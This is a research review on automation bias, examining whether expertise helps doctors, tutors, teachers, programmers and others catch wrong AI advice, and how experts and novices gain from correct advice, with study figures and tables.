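An experiment shows how people can follow wrong advice less often without being any better at recognising it. In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 47 trained tutors and 48 lay people to judge whether a tutor had praised a student effectively, for instance by commending effort rather than talent. Everyone first completed a short lesson on effective praise. An AI then gave verdicts that were right 80% of the time.

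| | Tutors | Lay people |
|---|---|---|
| AI-wrong cases, without the verdict | 48.4% | 46.4% |
| AI-wrong cases, with the verdict | 34.0% | 24.5% |
| AI-right cases, without the verdict | 74.9% | 77.7% |
| AI-right cases, with the verdict | 79.4% | 86.6% |

When shown the AI's verdict, tutors did better than lay people if the verdict was wrong and worse if it was right. Tutors were less ready to follow the AI (*c* = −0.62, against −0.90 for lay people) but no better at telling when to follow it (*d′* = 0.41, against 0.42), according to signal detection measures calculated from these averages. When the AI also gave written reasons, tutors followed 75% of its wrong verdicts, nearly as many as lay people did (80%).

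The tutors had expert training, but without the AI they were no more accurate than lay people. Their training may have led them to trust their own judgement more. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) summarises earlier research that found a similar pattern, in which experts tended to reject even good advice and novices tended to follow even bad advice.

Evidence from programming is mixed. *Judgment-Centred Software Engineering Education* (2026) describes a 2024 study in which stronger beginners could ignore an assistant's poor suggestions, but those suggestions could further mislead struggling beginners. However, in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) found no sign that experience helped 86 programmers judge AI-written checks on code.

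*Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) studied investment advice but did not sort it into right and wrong, so it is less informative about error detection. People with less investment expertise felt more influenced by the AI than people with more expertise, but the two groups did not differ by a statistically significant amount in how far they moved towards its recommendations.

### How much the gap grows

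The table below compares the lead of the most experienced group over the least experienced one in each experiment. The baseline is performance without advice where researchers measured it, and performance with correct advice otherwise. The figures are differences in accuracy, except for Kim and colleagues, where they are differences in how often readers rated a falsely marked place as certainly free of an aneurysm.

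| Study | Participants | Baseline | Lead at baseline | Lead with wrong advice | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | 9 | No advice | 0 points | 40 points | +40 |
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues | 20 | Right advice | 13.3 points | 44.0 points | +30.7 |
| Dratsch and colleagues | 27 | Right advice, other cases | 2.6 points | 25.7 points | +23.1 |
| Rainey and colleagues | 94 | No advice | 9.6 points | 14.9 points | +5.3 |
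| Chen and colleagues | 95 | No advice | 2.0 points | 9.5 points | +7.5 |
| Hedman and colleagues | 259 | No advice | 21 points | 19 points | −2 |

The gap grew by more than 20 points in all three studies with fewer than 30 participants, and by less than 8 points in all three with more than 90. Small studies are more likely to produce extreme results by chance, and researchers may be more likely to publish striking results. The measured growth also depends on the baseline. Correct advice can raise novices nearly to the level of experts, as it may have done in the mammography experiment, which makes the gap appear to grow more when the advice is wrong.

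The small studies may also have compared people whose skills differed more. All three tested radiologists or residents on the kind of image or report they had trained to interpret. Hedman and colleagues grouped doctors by years of general clinical work, which they acknowledge may not match experience with ear infections. If expertise helps only when it closely matches the task, the more experienced doctors would have had a smaller advantage. A large study of specialists that also tested them without AI could show which explanation is right.

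### How knowledge exposes an error

These experiments recorded people's answers, ratings and trust, but very little of their reasoning. Explanations of what experts do differently are therefore partly inference.

The simplest explanation is that experts can work out their own answer. According to Sánchez, experienced doctors store much of their knowledge as "illness scripts", which link a disease to the people who tend to get it, the way it develops and the signs it produces. A doctor who recognises such a pattern can notice when a wrong suggestion conflicts with it, while a novice who doesn't may miss the conflict. The aneurysm study fits this account. Without the AI, neuroradiologists took 154 seconds per scan and trainees took 228, and readers with more experience gave fewer unsure ratings.

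Experts may not need to form this judgement before they see the advice. Sánchez proposes that good use of AI starts with the doctor's own hypotheses, but Kim and colleagues told the readers in their study to look at the AI's marks first. The false marks still did not sway the neuroradiologists as a group, so they could apparently judge the scan independently after seeing the marks, at least when they had plenty of time.

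Experts can also recognise what the AI has mistaken for something else. Of the ten false marks in the aneurysm study, five were on loops in a blood vessel, three on funnel-shaped widenings where a smaller artery branches off, and two on small branches, all of which can resemble an aneurysm. A neuroradiologist who knows these structures can explain why the software marked the spot, whereas a trainee may see only a bulge. Likewise, a resident who knows which features suggest cancer can tell that a low risk estimate doesn't fit the description of a suspicious lump.

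When an error is not visible, a person has to know which check would reveal it. One of the functions in the experiment by Kaufman and colleagues takes two lists and returns the items they share, each listed once. An AI wrote a test to check the function's answers, but the test failed to remove repeated items. For the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], the function should return [1], but the test expects [1, 1] and so rejects the correct answer. Only 10% of the participants who judged this test recognised that it was wrong. The test works correctly on lists without repeats, so finding the error by trying examples requires a list that repeats a shared item.

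Kaufman and colleagues also asked ten other programmers to think aloud while judging such tests. When they judged a test to be wrong, they used a counterexample like this one in 18 of 29 cases, usually to confirm a suspicion they already had. Seven of the 12 answers that relied at least partly on intuition were wrong. Checking also took time. In the main experiment, participants spent an average of 123 seconds on wrong tests they rejected and 97 seconds on those they accepted.

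In a preliminary study for *LexPilot* (2026), a benchmark for legal AI, eight law students and eight other undergraduates read about real civil cases for two minutes each and then described them from memory to a legal assistant. The law students included 86.6% of the facts that experts considered key to the dispute, and the others included 68.1%. Knowing which facts decide a case should help someone choose which parts of an AI's answer to check, but the study didn't test this because the students were not looking for errors.

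People who notice an error do not always act on it. When residents in the breast imaging study chose the right BI-RADS category despite a wrong estimate, they still followed the estimate in deciding what to do next 19.4% of the time. Two readers in the aneurysm study said they would feel compelled to follow up the AI's findings for legal reasons, even if they doubted them.

Knowledge also helps little if the person never looks where the error is. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an eye-tracking study in which the median share of cancers that radiologists detected fell from 71% to 39% when the AI missed them. The radiologists also looked at those cancers less often and for less time. The experiments in which experts best resisted the AI's errors did not test this. Kim and colleagues studied false marks but not missed aneurysms, and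 the written breast cases already described the abnormality, so the residents did not have to find it.

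## When does expertise fail to protect?

In flight-simulator experiments in the 1990s, Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and colleagues gave professional pilots false automated alerts, such as a warning of an engine fire when the other instruments showed a healthy engine. The pilots tended to follow the alerts and shut the engine down. Sánchez traces the first description of automation bias to aviation research of this kind. The experiments show that professional experience doesn't make people immune to a machine's errors, but without a group of novices facing the same alerts, they can't show whether experience helps. Obeying the fire warning may also have been a sensible precaution, since ignoring a real fire can be far worse than losing one engine.

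Studies in which more skilled or better-informed people did no better than others, or did worse, more strongly challenge the claim that expertise protects.

### Skilled readers of mammograms

Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to discriminate between computer-aided and computer-hindered decisions*, reanalysed an experiment on software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms. Fifty professionals (30 radiologists, 15 radiographers and 5 breast clinicians) had read films from 180 cases twice, once with the marks and once without. Sixty of the cases were cancers, including 20 that screening had missed. The original researchers found no significant effect on the number of cancers caught or false alarms raised, and no evidence that the software affected able and less able readers differently.

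Povyakalo and colleagues suspected that this average combined effects in opposite directions. They first scored each reader's skill without the software as sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. Sensitivity is the share of cancers that a reader recalls for further tests, and specificity is the share of healthy cases that the reader does not recall. A reader who recalls 80% of the cancers and 20% of the healthy cases scores 0.8 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.6, and one who recalls cases at random scores 0. The 50 readers scored between 0.37 and 0.76. The researchers measured each cancer's difficulty as the share of readers who missed it without the software. This share averaged 24% across the 60 cancers, 18 of which every reader caught.

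Povyakalo and colleagues then used two statistical models, one for readings with the software and one for readings without it, to estimate the chance that a reader of a given skill would catch a cancer of a given difficulty. The difference between the two estimates suggested that the software helped readers of medium skill on fairly easy cancers and hindered the best readers on harder ones. At the worst point, a highly skilled reader's estimated chance of catching a cancer that half of the readers missed fell from 73.5% without the software to 51.0% with it.

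Povyakalo and colleagues used a plot of these estimates to decide where to divide the readers and the cancers into groups, then returned to the raw results for each group. For the 44 less discriminating readers, the software raised sensitivity on the 45 easier cancers by 0.016 (95% confidence interval 0.003 to 0.028), an average of less than one extra cancer caught per reader. For the 6 most discriminating readers, it lowered sensitivity on the 15 difficult cancers by 0.145 (0.034 to 0.257), an average of about two more cancers missed per reader.

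| | 45 easier cancers | 15 difficult cancers |
|---|---|---|
| Caught by the 44 less discriminating readers, without the software | 89.8% | 29.3% |
| Caught by the 6 most discriminating readers, without the software | 92.2% | 40.4% |
| Correctly marked by the software | 82.2% | 26.7% |

Without the software, the six best readers led the others by 11 points on difficult cancers, where their skill mattered most. A loss of 14.5 points would take them to about 26%, below where the others started. If the result is real, the software eliminated the experts' lead on these cancers.

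We have good reason to doubt the size of this effect. The analysis was exploratory, and Povyakalo and colleagues chose the groups after the fact, dividing readers at the skill level where the estimated effect seemed to change from help to harm. The groups therefore partly reflect the result that the comparison was meant to check, and the confidence intervals do not account for this. The main finding also depends on only six readers and about 90 decisions.

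Luck could have produced part of the loss, because the six readers' high scores came from the same unaided session that served as their baseline. If some of them caught a few extra difficult cancers by chance in that session, they would tend to do worse in the session with the software even if it had no effect. Povyakalo and colleagues doubt that this mattered much, because readers' skill scores did not correlate significantly with the share of cancers they caught. But the correlation was close to significant (*p* = 0.08), so it is only weak evidence against luck.

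It is also unclear how the software would have misled the best readers. One possibility is an omission error, in which the reader takes the absence of a mark to mean there is no cancer. The software marked few of the difficult cancers, and radiologists caught significantly fewer cancers with it than without it in two further experiments, which used cases chosen because the software often failed to mark the cancer. In the statistical models, however, the best readers' largest loss was on cancers that the software had marked correctly. When Povyakalo and colleagues repeated the raw comparison separately for correctly and incorrectly marked cancers, they found no significant effect in either group.

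### Experience and the average benefit

A larger experiment on chest X-rays shows how easily luck can create this kind of pattern. In it, 140 radiologists estimated the probabilities of 15 findings, such as fluid around the lungs, with and without seeing an AI's estimates. The AI's benefit was how much closer it brought a radiologist's estimates to a reference value, on a scale from 0 to 100.

When the researchers measured unaided skill and benefit on the same cases, weaker radiologists seemed to gain the most from the AI and stronger ones seemed to do worse with it. When they measured skill and benefit on separate sets of cases, the association between the two was no longer statistically significant. Povyakalo and colleagues used the same cases to define skill and to measure the loss.

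Experience did not predict who benefited from the AI either. The researchers compared radiologists with more and less than the median of six years of experience, chest imaging specialists with other radiologists, and people who had used AI tools with people who had not. None of these characteristics, alone or combined, made a significant difference to the overall benefit. Individual results ranged from estimates that were on average 1.4 points closer to the reference value with the AI to estimates that were 1.3 points further away. Radiologists who were more accurate without the AI generally remained more accurate with it.

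This is good evidence against using seniority to decide who should get an AI assistant, but only indirect evidence about error detection. The benefit is an average over all cases, and the AI was close to the reference value in the great majority of them. Experienced radiologists could have been much better than less experienced ones at resisting the AI's large errors without noticeably changing the average, as in the earlier invented example.

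Large AI errors clearly harmed the accuracy of radiologists as a group. AI estimates within 20 points of the reference value reduced the radiologists' own error by 0.7 points on average, while estimates more than 80 points off increased it by about 17 points. Errors that large affected only 371 judgements, compared with more than 176,000 in the accurate range, so there would be little data for comparing senior and junior radiologists on them.

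### Teachers and unfair grades

The errors in these imaging studies were hard to see, but *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested professionals on an error that anyone could find by counting the correct answers. The participants were 1,339 working teachers in Greece, according to Silicon Canals, a technology news site. Each teacher reviewed a student's exercise in the subject they teach, with a suggested mark of 5. Some saw an exercise with four of five answers correct. The fair mark was 8, so the suggestion was harsh. Others saw an exercise with only one correct answer. The fair mark was 2, so the suggestion was generous. The suggested mark was labelled as coming from either another teacher or an AI system.

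Goulas and colleagues measured how far teachers' revised marks were from the fair marks. PsyPost reports that the gap was 22% larger when harsh marks were labeled as AI than when the same marks were labeled as human. For generous marks, the label made no statistically significant difference.

The work and the mark were identical under both labels, so the teachers' knowledge and the difficulty of the exercise can't explain the difference. The label must have changed either how carefully teachers checked the mark or how willing they were to overrule it. General faith in AI doesn't explain this well, because it should also have made teachers less likely to correct the generous marks. Perhaps teachers assumed that a machine was applying a strict standard consistently, or felt uneasy about raising its mark. These explanations are guesses, because the experiment didn't record teachers' reasons.

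The 22% is relative to the part of a colleague's harsh mark that teachers also left uncorrected. If they left a student one point short on average after a colleague's mark, they would have left the student 1.22 points short after the AI's. That difference is small for one exercise, but it could matter if a school used such a system for all its grading.

Monash University's *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans* reports that, in the same experiment, younger teachers, those with postgraduate qualifications and those who felt confident with technology were the least likely to challenge a harsh AI mark. Megalokonomou calls this counterintuitive because these teachers might seem the most capable users of AI. The result is mixed evidence on whether expertise protects. Postgraduate qualifications are a common marker of expertise, yet teachers who had them were less likely to object.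 But younger teachers usually have less experience, so their deference fits the claim that experience protects. The three groups probably overlap, since younger teachers may be more likely to feel confident with technology. The experiment also had no comparison group of people who don't teach, so it can't show whether teachers as a whole catch more errors than novices.

### Does knowing about AI help?

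The confident teachers raise the question of whether knowing about AI protects people the way knowing the subject is supposed to. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course on language models that included critical evaluation of their output. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictional patients and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT. Half of the physicians got error-free suggestions. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the suggestions for three of the six patients. According to NEJM Clinician, these errors were clinically significant, and about 70% of the physicians in both groups chose to consult ChatGPT.

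Three other physicians scored the diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each participant was in. The average score was 84.9% with error-free suggestions and 73.3% with flawed ones, a difference of 14.0 percentage points after statistical adjustment (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Participants' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free suggestions and 76.1% with flawed ones, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points. If these averages cover all six patients and only the wrong suggestions did harm, the losses on the three patients with wrong suggestions were about twice as large.

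Neither a medical degree nor a course on AI was enough to protect these physicians. The course may still have helped, but everyone in the trial had taken it, so there were no untrained physicians to compare them with. As in the breast imaging study, part of the difference may come from right advice helping physicians rather than wrong advice harming them. A separate trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested an additional safeguard with 72 AI-trained physicians.

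Cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point, who also receive instruction in AI, did better than a comparison group. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Participants judged from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then saw a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

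On the easier aircraft, cadets switched to wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and the public did so in 9.0%. These percentages include trials where the advice was correct and this mistake was impossible. When the advice was wrong, the estimated chance of following it was 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, based on a statistical model that adjusted for age, sex, practice scores, and background and beliefs about AI.

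Kahn and colleagues also report that the two groups rejected right AI advice about equally often, in 44.4% of trials for cadets and 45.1% for the public. This measure doesn't show whether the cadets were better at telling right advice from wrong or just more stubborn. The advice was right or wrong at random, so it should have been right in about half the trials, and rejecting right advice in 45% of all trials would mean rejecting it nine times in ten. That rate is so high that the measure probably includes many people who kept their answer because the advice agreed with it. The cadets also changed their answers less often overall, which fits a general reluctance to take advice.

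The cadets switched in 8.5% of trials when told the source had been extensively tested and trained, and in 4.6% when told it was still being tested. The public barely distinguished between the two. Paying attention to a system's testing is a good habit, but it couldn't help anyone find errors in this experiment because both sources were wrong equally often.

It is unclear why the cadets were more resistant. They knew more about AI than the public did and were much better at the task in practice rounds, getting 77% correct compared with the public's 52%, which is barely better than guessing. Yet neither AI background nor practice scores predicted who would follow wrong advice once the statistical model controlled for group. The cadets may also have differed in motivation, military training or how seriously they took the survey, and they took it in 2025, three years after the public did. The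 study is therefore stronger evidence that the two groups differed than that any kind of expertise was the reason.

The public sample came from an earlier survey experiment with 9,000 adults, which Horowitz and Kahn reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023). They found a pattern like the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their knowledge. People with the least background in AI were slightly inclined to avoid its advice. Over-reliance appeared among people with a little more background and levelled off among those with the most.

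If this pattern holds for individuals as they learn, a short introduction to AI could make some people more likely to follow its mistakes. But the survey compared different people at one time and didn't track how anyone learned. It also included very few people with detailed knowledge: only 25 of the 9,000 answered both factual questions about AI correctly. The result is consistent with the Greek teachers' behaviour, but confidence with technology isn't a measure of knowledge about AI, so the two findings may have different causes.

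### Where expertise protects least

Experts are most likely to be misled by AI advice on difficult cases, where they may have no firm answer of their own to compare it with. The assistant is often weakest on the same cases, as the software was in Povyakalo and colleagues' data, so neither is well placed to correct the other. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review on medical education, reports that users defer more to an AI as its output becomes harder to check. But expertise can also fail to protect on easy tasks, as it did when the Greek teachers did simple marking.

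A record of reliable advice also makes errors harder to catch. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of automation research in which people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. Experimenters use this tendency. Dratsch and colleagues began the mammography experiment with correct suggestions, and Chen and colleagues began their tutoring experiment with five so that participants wouldn't lose confidence in the AI.

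Expertise offers no obvious protection against trusting a reliable assistant too much, because it is reasonable to rely on a source that is usually right. A doctor who checks every suggestion from an assistant that is right 99 times in 100 will rarely find an error, and may start to check less carefully. Improving the assistant therefore reduces the number of errors but may raise the chance that a given error gets through. Whether experts become less careful more slowly than novices is an open question that matters for assistants that make few mistakes.

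*The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's department of biomedical informatics, describes research in which both physicians and lay people deferred more to an AI when they saw its recommendation before making their own judgement. The effect on physicians was particularly strong when they saw a language model's explanation first. The neuroradiologists in the aneurysm experiment resisted false marks that they saw first, possibly because a mark only shows where to look, while an explanation also gives reasons to accept the answer.

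Time pressure probably weakens experts' protection, but the evidence for this is thinner. *automation bias in physician llm diagnostic reasoning*, a registry entry for the trial of AI-trained physicians, lists time constraints and fatigue among the factors that can worsen automation bias, but the trial did not vary either. Its physicians had an average of 12.5 minutes per patient, and the flawed suggestions still lowered their scores. The aircraft experiment gave people only 7 or 10 seconds per aircraft, but it also varied how much of the aircraft they could see, so it can't isolate the effect of time.

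There is still good reason to expect time pressure to matter, because checking takes time, as it did for the programmers in Kaufman and colleagues' experiment. A hurried expert may still recognise a familiar error at once, but will be less likely to find one that requires a counterexample or a second look. Experts would then lose much of their advantage on unfamiliar errors while keeping it on familiar ones.

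Expertise may also fail at the edge of a person's specialty. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong AI output more often than others. Job titles can hide this problem. The trained tutors in Chen and colleagues' study were only 22 years old on average, and without the AI they did no better than lay people. With the AI's help, the tutors got 71.6% of the judgements right and the lay people 75.5%, averaged over the four ways the AI presented its advice.

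Working within one's specialty does not always protect against errors either. The Greek teachers were marking exercises in their own subjects, and chest specialists benefited no more from the AI than other radiologists did. But people working outside their specialty face an additional risk because they may keep an expert's confidence without the relevant knowledge. For example, a heart specialist who asks an assistant about a rash knows enough medicine to follow its explanation and may wrongly assume they can tell whether it is correct.

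## Who gains more when the assistant is right, and does the gain last?

Correct advice usually raises novices' accuracy by more percentage points than experts', because novices have more mistakes to correct. It can therefore shrink the overall gap, as in the earlier invented example, even if experts remain better at catching the assistant's errors. But novices may not keep the gain if they use the assistant for work that would have taught them to do without it.

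### Gains among doctors

In *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation*, Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested an assistant that recommends treatment for ischemic stroke, in which a clot cuts off blood to part of the brain. Doctors must decide quickly whether to dissolve the clot with drugs, remove it mechanically or give standard medical care. Twelve physicians chose treatments for written cases based on 161 real patients, and saw recommendations from the language model DeepSeek-R1 for only some of the cases. A choice counted as correct if it matched the final decision of the hospital's specialist team.

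Overall accuracy rose from 73.1% to 88.6%. Junior doctors who did not specialise in stroke improved from 60.0% to 84.6%, senior non-specialists from 66.7% to 85.0%, and junior specialists from 66.7% to 83.3%. The expert specialists did not improve by a statistically significant amount, but there were only two of them and they had little room to improve.

With the assistant, the three less expert groups scored within two points of each other and close to the 83.0% that the assistant had scored by itself on earlier cases. They could have done about as well by adopting every recommendation. The study is good evidence that the assistant raised accuracy, but Yan and colleagues did not report results separately for cases the assistant got wrong, so we can't tell from it whether anyone recognised a bad recommendation.

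AuntMinnie's *AI diagnostic aid helps novice MRI readers, but experts not so much* reports that a study by Severin Schramm and colleagues in the journal *Radiology* found a similar pattern with brain MRI scans. The 12 readers were four neuroradiologists, four radiology residents, and four neurology or neurosurgery residents without formal radiology training. They described 40 scans in writing and listed the three most likely diagnoses for each. The language model GPT-4.1 then suggested diagnoses based on each reader's description, and the readers could revise their lists.

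The residents without radiology training gained 19.4 percentage points, and the neuroradiologists gained 4.4, which was not statistically significant. The gap between these two groups shrank from about 40 points to 25.

The novices gained the most even though they received worse advice. GPT-4.1 worked from the readers' descriptions, and the novices' were less accurate and less complete. GPT-4.1 and two other models were right 63% to 67% of the time with the novices' descriptions and 79% to 84% with the neuroradiologists'. Expertise can therefore improve the advice people receive as well as their judgement of it. Experiments that give everyone identical advice don't measure the effect of expertise on the advice itself.

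A third study, *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026), found almost no difference between its groups. In it, 27 attending orthopaedic physicians and 15 orthopaedic doctors in more senior posts diagnosed 40 rare diseases from written descriptions. They diagnosed every case alone, then again on the same day after seeing suggestions from the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose main diagnosis was right in 36 cases. The study excluded junior doctors, so it compared experienced doctors with more experienced ones.

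| Study | Group | Alone | With the assistant | Gain | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke | Junior non-specialists | 60.0% | 84.6% | 24.6 points | 62% |
| Stroke | Senior non-specialists | 66.7% | 85.0% | 18.3 points | 55% |
| Stroke | Junior specialists | 66.7% | 83.3% | 16.6 points | 50% |
| Brain MRI | Neurology and neurosurgery residents | 43.2% | 62.6% | 19.4 points | 34% |
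| Brain MRI | Radiology residents | 59.6% | 74.4% | 14.7 points | 36% |
| Brain MRI | Neuroradiologists | 83.1% | 87.5% | 4.4 points | 26% |
| Orthopaedics | Attending physicians | 42.2% | 68.8% | 26.6 points | 46% |
| Orthopaedics | Senior physicians | 58.7% | 83.3% | 24.7 points | 60% |

The last column divides each gain by the share of cases the group got wrong without the assistant, which gives the share of errors removed. On this measure, the three groups in the MRI study are much closer together, and the senior orthopaedic doctors benefited more than their less senior colleagues. Percentage points are more useful to a hospital estimating how many misdiagnoses it would avoid, but the share of errors removed better shows how well people used the advice, because it accounts for how many errors they had to correct.

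### Why claims about subgroups are often weak

To show that one group gains more than another, researchers have to test the difference between the two gains, called an interaction. A significant gain among novices and a non-significant gain among experts do not establish that difference, especially with only two experts.

The orthopaedic study tested whether the two groups benefited differently and got a *P* value of .10. If both groups benefited equally, chance would produce a difference at least this large about one time in ten, so the result could be due to chance. An equivalent analysis in a second statistics program gave a *P* value of .72. Li, Ma and colleagues warn that their model may be unstable and that the study was too small to show that the groups benefited equally.

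A cruder analysis of the same answers counted a case as solved by a group if more than half of the group's doctors got it right. Without the assistant, the senior group solved 23 cases and the attending physicians solved 16, a statistically significant difference. With the assistant, they solved 33 and 27. The senior group's lead shrank by only one case, from seven to six, but that was enough to make the difference no longer significant, so the gap appeared to close.

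The study provides only weak evidence that doctors resist wrong advice. None of the 1,680 pairs of answers changed from right to wrong, but Claude's main diagnosis was wrong in only four cases. Most doctors in both groups had already got those cases wrong, so few right answers could have changed.

One of the four cases provides weak evidence that expertise helped. Claude's main diagnosis was wrong, but its five alternatives included the correct one, asphyxiating thoracic dystrophy, a rare disorder of bone growth. After seeing the list, most of the senior doctors diagnosed the case correctly, while most of the attending physicians did not.

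### When experts discount good advice

Experts can lose much of the benefit of an accurate assistant by trusting it too little. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) asked 227 radiologists to estimate the probability of abnormalities on chest X-rays. The radiologists saw an AI's estimates for some readings and the patient's clinical history for others. The researchers compared their estimates with the combined judgement of five experienced chest specialists.

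The AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, and a statistical combination of its estimates with a radiologist's own would have been more accurate than 86% of them. Yet seeing the AI's estimates did not improve the radiologists' average accuracy, even though their own estimates moved about 18% closer to the AI's. Seeing the clinical history, by contrast, reduced their average error by 4%.

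Agarwal and colleagues explain this result with a model of how people combine two sources of evidence. The model uses odds, which are the probability that an abnormality is present divided by the probability that it is absent:

log(final odds) = *b* × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + *d* × log(odds from the radiologist's own reading)

The strength of the AI's evidence is how many times more likely its output would be if the abnormality were present than if it were absent. Someone who correctly combined the AI's evidence with their own would give each a weight of 1. The radiologists gave the AI's evidence a weight (*b*) of 0.26 and their own a weight (*d*) of 0.88.

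Suppose a radiologist puts the probability of an abnormality at 50%, and the AI then supplies new evidence with a strength of 9. The radiologist should raise the probability to 90%, but with a *b* of 0.26 raises it only to about 64%.

This caution can't explain why the AI sometimes made the radiologists less accurate. People who give good evidence too little weight but otherwise use it correctly should still do at least as well as they would without it. The radiologists also mistakenly treated the AI's estimate as independent of their own reading, even though both came from the same X-ray. If a radiologist and an AI both react to the same faint shadow, the AI's opinion adds less than a separate test would, and counting it as separate evidence gives the shadow too much weight.

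The error was clearest when the AI's prediction was uncertain, with an estimated probability between 20% and 60%. The radiologists then tended to raise their own estimates, although combining the evidence correctly would have lowered them on average. The AI's predictions improved accuracy when they gave a very low probability of an abnormality and reduced accuracy when they were uncertain, and these effects roughly cancelled out.

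Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, most cases should go either to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone. Results varied widely around the average, and 48% of the radiologists became more accurate with the AI. In the previous section's analysis of this experiment's data, experience did not predict who benefited. Agarwal and colleagues cite more recent work in which radiologists who judged their own ability more accurately gained more. The relevant skill may therefore be knowing when to doubt oneself rather than knowing radiology.

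### An AI and a familiar test

Radiologists might have discounted the AI for good reasons, such as doubts about its accuracy. Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026), in *AI adoption by human experts*, largely ruled out this explanation by comparing an AI with a familiar test of equal accuracy. They showed 372 Danish primary care physicians descriptions of invented patients who might have a urinary tract infection. Each physician estimated the probability of an infection, saw a positive or negative result, and then gave a new estimate. The result came from a dipstick (a strip dipped into a urine sample) for some physicians and from an AI for others.

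The researchers told physicians that the dipstick and the AI would each detect 80% of infections and correctly clear 60% of uninfected patients. A physician who initially estimated a 50% chance of infection should therefore have moved to 67% after a positive result from either, and to 25% after a negative one. Physicians' estimates actually moved by an average of 18.5 percentage points after a dipstick result and 10.9 points after an AI prediction, 41% less.

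Much of the difference came from physicians who dismissed the AI. About 34% of those who saw AI predictions largely ignored them, while 7% ignored the dipstick. These physicians were no older than the others, and their records showed no sign of worse prescribing, but their clinics used less technology, such as video consultations. Many gave general distrust or a lack of transparency as their reason. None mentioned legal liability, unlike two readers in the aneurysm study.

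Physicians who did use the AI responded to its positive results as strongly as others did to a positive dipstick, but they gave its negative results too little weight. With these accuracy figures, a negative result is more informative than a positive one. Physicians understood this about the dipstick, probably because medical training teaches them to use it mainly to rule out infection. They did not apply this reasoning to an AI with identical figures, so they were 15 percentage points less likely to withdraw a planned antibiotic prescription after a negative AI result than after a negative dipstick.

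The physicians also repeated the radiologists' mistake of counting the same evidence twice. In three more cases, they saw both an AI prediction and a dipstick result. Some physicians knew that the AI had already used the dipstick result, while others knew that it had not. Both groups changed their estimates by about the same amount, although the first group had received less new information.

Neither experiment included novices, so neither can show that experts discount AI more than novices do. Studies that compared both groups had mixed results. The trained tutors in Chen and colleagues' study were less willing than lay people to follow an AI, whether it was right or wrong. But the experienced doctors in Hedman and colleagues' study accepted more correct advice than students did. In the orthopaedic study, the senior doctors corrected 60% of their initial errors and the attending physicians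 corrected 46%. Under-reliance is common among experts but not inevitable.

### Levelling and widening outside medicine

Customer support provides some of the best-known evidence that AI narrows gaps. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,179 support agents. An AI assistant raised productivity by 14% on average and by 34% among the least skilled agents, while the best agents gained very little. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) report that less skilled workers also tended to gain the most in studies of consulting, legal questions and writing.

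Shen and Tamkin note one exception, a study in which Otis and colleagues (2024) gave small business owners in Kenya access to advice from GPT-4. Results improved for owners whose businesses had been performing well and worsened for those whose businesses had been performing poorly.

The difference may come from how much judgement the work requires. A support agent answers questions that customers have already asked, many of them the same, whereas a business owner has to decide what to ask and which suggestions suit the business. This fits An's distinction between routine and complex tasks. But Otis and colleagues defined high performers by revenue, so another possible explanation is that these owners had more money to act on good advice. Neither study shows specifically how people responded to wrong advice.

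A small study of programming students shows that students with similar results can differ in how well they detect errors. In *The Widening Gap*, Prather, Reeves and colleagues (2024) watched 21 students on an introductory course write a short program that checks whether a series of numbers contains more positive or more negative values. The students could use ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code as the user types. They described their thinking aloud while an eye tracker recorded where they looked.

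All but one student produced a working program within 35 minutes, but the recordings suggest that the students differed in ability more than this result implies. Some used the tools to write code they had already planned and ignored wrong suggestions. Others let the tools interrupt or mislead them, and finished with too high an opinion of their work. Students with lower grades tended to have more of these difficulties (correlation −0.50).

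The problem persisted even though the students' professor had often used class time to discuss wrong or misleading answers from the tools. The students came from a single class and all of them used AI, so the study can't show that the tools caused the gap, but it does show that people researchers would normally group together as novices can differ greatly in how well they handle an assistant's mistakes.

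### When the assistant is taken away

Novices who perform well only while they have an assistant may be no better at judging its answers than before. Shen and Tamkin tested this with 52 programmers who had to learn Trio, a code library for programs that do several things at once. Most had at least four years of coding experience, but they were novices with Trio. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks, and half could use a GPT-4o assistant that could write correct solutions to both. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

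The group with the assistant averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for the other group, according to Anthropic, the AI company behind the study. The assistant did not make people significantly faster. The groups differed most on the debugging questions, which asked people to find and explain errors in code.

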